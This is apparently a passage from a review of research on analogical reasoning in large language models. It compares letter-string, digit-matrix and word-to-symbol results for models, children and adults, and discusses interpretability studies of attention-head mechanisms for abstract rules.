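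Besides counting, the code also turned an unfamiliar row of letters into 6 7 8 9, and ordinary number sequences are common on the web. A model that relied on similar training material should also do better after that change, so the improvement doesn't distinguish sharply between the two explanations.

Webb's team anticipates this objection in the journal version. They argue that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in a familiar form, and that this is the basic role of analogy in problem solving. GPT-4 was given only the unfamiliar version and converted it without being told to. I think this is their best reply, because it fits their earlier emphasis on re-representation and because recognizing that order is what matters in a string of letters is part of solving the problem. But looking up an item's position in a list is one of the most routine operations in programming,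 so GPT-4's use of it is weak evidence against reliance on familiar material.

The 2023 claim was about GPT-3 answering from a short prompt, with no code and no written-out steps. The code experiment tests a later model, GPT-4, with a tool that does part of the task. Webb and colleagues say that the tool only prepares the inputs to the analogy, but they concede that people don't need code to count items in a list. The experiment is good evidence that a system built around a language model can solve these problems. It is much weaker evidence for the original claim about GPT-3, because GPT-4 without the tool still failed nearly four problems in five.

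## How other and later models have done

OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that produced the main 2023 results, so other researchers can no longer test it. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the tests on Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. They reused the original digit matrices and letter strings, and added story problems to increase that test's statistical power.

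The replication with Mixtral reproduced two of the three results. GPT-3 had beaten the students on digit matrices and done worse than them on the stories, and the replication found significant effects in the same directions. But Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings, which had already been the most doubtful of GPT-3's leads. The lead on digit matrices looks more solid, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also beaten people on them, and the replication suggests that it isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. Because the replication reused the original problems, it can't show how any of the models solve them.

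### Children, adults and four models from 2024

Hodel and West had only speculated about how children would do on these puzzles. In April 2026, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, by Stevenson, Pafford, Mitchell and a fourth author, reported results from 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models from 2024. Each model took the test about 55 times, with the letters shifted slightly each time.

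The puzzles were shorter than Webb's so that children could manage them. In the easiest, a b changes to a c, and the solver has to change g h in the same way. Others doubled the letters, moved back one letter or jumped forward two. Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then matching sets in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. The models received the Greek letters as names, such as "alpha", and were given the full alphabet with every problem.

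| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Neither adults' nor children's scores changed significantly when the alphabet changed. Every model scored lower in Greek than in Latin, and lower still with symbols. GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children in the Latin alphabet and 19 points lower with symbols. This is a clear example of the pattern that Hodel and West thought mattered, in which the solver that does worse on familiar problems is better at applying its skill to unfamiliar ones.

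A further test, by Stevenson and colleagues, bears on the argument that models fail because they can't count through a list. They showed four models an alphabet and asked in words for the letter one or two places before or after a given letter. All four did better with neighboring letters than with letters two places away. That supports Webb's side on the larger step. People also found the larger step harder. Adults solved 82% of the puzzles with a two-letter jump and 97% of the easiest ones.

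The same test also produced evidence against the counting explanation. Claude 3.5 found letters about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 0.68 to 0.46. GPT-4o did well on the Greek list, but its score still dropped 22 points on the Greek analogies. Llama's results fit the counting explanation better, because it did badly with symbols on both tasks.

The other test used analogies with a single rule, such as "if d changes to c, what does h change to?" In the Latin alphabet, the models could apply every rule. With a list of symbols, they could still repeat a symbol, which doesn't depend on the list's order, but all of them had trouble moving forward two places or back one, even though moving back one requires hardly any counting. Claude 3.5 did well when the question named the relation but had trouble when it had to work out the relation from an example,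 which is the part that makes the task an analogy. The researchers tried each rule only five times, so small differences between models mean little.

Another result is hard to explain by counting. The Greek letters were in the order of Unicode, the standard that gives every computer character a number, but the symbols were not, so Stevenson and colleagues rearranged the symbols to match. Claude 3.5's score on the symbol problems rose from 0.40 to 0.72, and Gemma's from 0.04 to 0.36. GPT-4o stayed at 0.60, and Llama's small gain was not significant. Rearranging a list shouldn't make it easier to count through, but it could help a model that has often seen the characters in that order, as approximate retrieval would predict. The samples were small, and the effect appeared in only two of the four models.

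### How far the scores can be trusted

Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which is enough for a short string but not for intermediate steps. The models therefore had to answer at once, while people could look along the alphabet for as long as they liked. The limit may also have cut off some answers that began with a few words of explanation. Answers using Greek letter names were at greater risk because the names take up more tokens than single letters, which may partly explain GPT-4o's surprising drop in Greek.

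The limit is reasonable for testing the 2023 claim, since GPT-3 had also answered without writing out steps, but it makes the study a poor guide to what a model can do when it is able to write them out. None of the four models was trained specifically for reasoning, so their scores are no basis for predicting whether the reasoning models of 2026 would succeed or fail on shuffled or invented alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell's final title sensibly specifies "GPT Models", which guards against reading such results too broadly.

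Scoring matters more in this study than in Lewis and Mitchell's, where people were more likely than the models to follow a valid alternative rule when they made an error. Here, people never gave the literal answer, but the models gave it 5% to 21% of the time (13% for GPT-4o). The totals don't show which alphabet those answers came from. If nearly all of GPT-4o's literal answers came from symbol problems, they would account for its entire drop on those problems. Llama's could account for at most about half of its drop.

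Llama's symbol score also depended on the setup. The models normally saw their earlier problems and answers along with each new problem, so that they could learn during the test as people do. In a smaller check, Llama scored 0.20 on symbols with this history and 0.43 without it. Without the history, it still did better in the Latin alphabet (0.67), but the gap was much smaller than in the main results.

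### Matching words to symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, avoided alphabets altogether and wrote new problems that link words to strings of characters:

- square → C C C
- rectangle → c c c
- circle → C C
- oval → ?

The answer is c c, because an oval is to a circle roughly as a rectangle is to a square. The solver has to work out which features of the words matter. This resembles the re-representation that Webb's team considers central to analogy. Musker and colleagues tested 194 people, mostly Brown University undergraduates, on four problems each.

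On the basic problems, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did not do significantly worse than people. Only 18 people took that version, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. GPT-3 matched the expected answer about half the time, and Musker and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of human-level performance may have been premature. But they used text-davinci-002, an older version than the one that produced Webb's main results, so their finding does not directly contradict his.

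The models resembled people less when the researchers changed how they presented the problems. Scrambling the order of the rows significantly lowered all three models' scores but didn't affect people's. Adding an irrelevant row, such as "pillow → A P", lowered people's and models' scores about equally.

People and the models differed most clearly when the words were meaningless. If the words on the left are banana, fireplace, bean and plug, the sensible strategy is to ignore them and complete the pattern on the right. People mostly did this, and their score was only about 0.15 lower than on the basic problems. GPT-4's fell by about 0.6 and Claude 3's by about 0.5. Both models completed the same patterns well without the words, so they had the necessary skill but failed to use it when the words were there. People were also misled when the first three words were related and only the last was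 random. Their score then fell by about 0.5 compared with the version without words.

A second set of problems shows that GPT-4 was weak at counting, as Webb et al. argued from their experiment with code. In one problem, each animal becomes a row of characters, with one character for each leg and a different character for mammals than for other animals. GPT-4 matched the expected answer about 70% of the time when only categories mattered, and beat people when it had to track two categories at once. When the length of the row depended on a number, such as the number of legs, it scored between 0.2 and 0.3, against 0.5 to 0.6 for people. It also produced the wrong number of characters in a simpler check that didn't require linking a word to a number.

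Claude 3 did not have that weakness, and its scores did not differ significantly from people's on any of the four types in this set. It was still sensitive to row order and meaningless words, which trouble with counting does not easily explain. Asking it to write out its steps helped little. Musker and colleagues think their results support both sides, because models can match people on new analogies but probably solve them in a different way.

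### What happens inside the models

Because similar scores can come from different methods, researchers, including Webb, have also examined how models work internally. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B handles simple rules. In an "ABA" pattern the third word repeats the first ("cat lamp cat"), and in an "ABB" pattern it repeats the second ("cat lamp lamp"). The model saw two complete examples of a pattern, made of random words, and finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

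Language models of this type contain many attention heads, small components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

1. Early heads label the last word of each example by its role, A or B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. Middle heads use the roles in the finished examples to predict which role comes next.
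3. Late heads find the word that has that role in the unfinished example and produce it as the answer.

The researchers call the last group "retrieval heads", but these look up a word in the prompt, which is different from approximate retrieval from training data.

To show that the heads cause the answer, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the relevant heads' activity between prompts pushed the model toward the answer for the other rule. Switching off the most important heads quickly cut the probability of a correct answer to almost zero, while switching off others had little effect until nearly all were gone.

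This is strong evidence that a language model can follow an abstract rule, because the words were random and the model couldn't have relied on having seen the sequences before. Yang and colleagues consider the result "strikingly at odds" with describing language models as approximate retrieval engines. They add that the role labels kept some information about the particular words, so the labels were not perfectly abstract.

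However, the rule is much simpler than those in the disputed puzzles. Completing "cat lamp cat" only requires noticing that two words are the same, and psychologists have tested seven-month-old infants with such patterns. The rule is most like the repetition rules in Stevenson's study, which the models could apply in every alphabet, whereas the dispute is mainly about rules that depend on order.

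Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, addressed that question more directly by looking for the same three stages in how models process Webb's letter strings. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the leading heads in the second and third stages also led on the word patterns, but the first stage relied on different heads. This suggests that the model uses partly the same mechanism for "repeat the first word" and "replace the last letter with its successor".

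The experiment used only the ordinary alphabet. The shared heads might carry the instruction "move to the next letter" while the letter comes from a memorized sequence. The model would then have an abstract rule but still fail with a shuffled alphabet. Running the same analysis on a shuffled alphabet would help settle this.

Gemma may rely on the familiar order of the alphabet. After two solved examples, it got 89% of successor problems right but only 18% of predecessor problems. On the predecessor problems, it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but found the new first letter only 24% of the time. Text usually runs through the alphabet forwards, so a model trained on text should find it harder to go backwards. But the children in Stevenson's study also did worst on the puzzle that moved back a letter, so this weakness isn't specific to machines.

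Wessel also found that a model can have the procedure for solving a pattern even when it mostly gets the answer wrong. With one example, Gemma completed only 17% of ABA patterns. When Wessel copied in the activity of the middle heads from a prompt with ten examples of the same rule, accuracy rose to 54%, even though the two prompts shared no words. Mitchell had objected in 2020 that GPT-3 needed solved examples. For this simple rule, at least, examples seem to strengthen a procedure that the model already has, so a low score with few examples doesn't prove that the procedure is missing.

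Webb's own recent work shows that the opposite mistake is also possible. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They then swapped a network's internal signal for role A with the one for role B, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. A high rate of switching, or "flip rate", means that the network is using abstract roles.

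The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more, although the networks with 100 words also solved new problems. In another experiment, each word had a single role throughout training. Those networks had a flip rate near zero but still got almost everything right on ordinary tests. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies could handle the change.

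Much like a shuffled alphabet, that test breaks a familiar association without changing the rule. The results support the reasoning behind Lewis and Mitchell's method, since a network can score almost perfectly on familiar problems without using the abstract rule. They also support Webb's view that learning from sufficiently varied examples can produce abstract rules. Even a plain network without attention heads developed them. Li and Webb caution that their networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in large models, and that training on mixed data at a much larger scale may work differently.

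The two sides still disagree. In November 2026, Li and Webb wrote that researchers still debate whether language models succeed through structured abstraction or surface patterns, and cited Lewis and Mitchell among the skeptics. Mitchell and her coauthors on the children's study said their findings so far are consistent with the view that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human. That conclusion is broad for a study of four models that had to answer within ten tokens.
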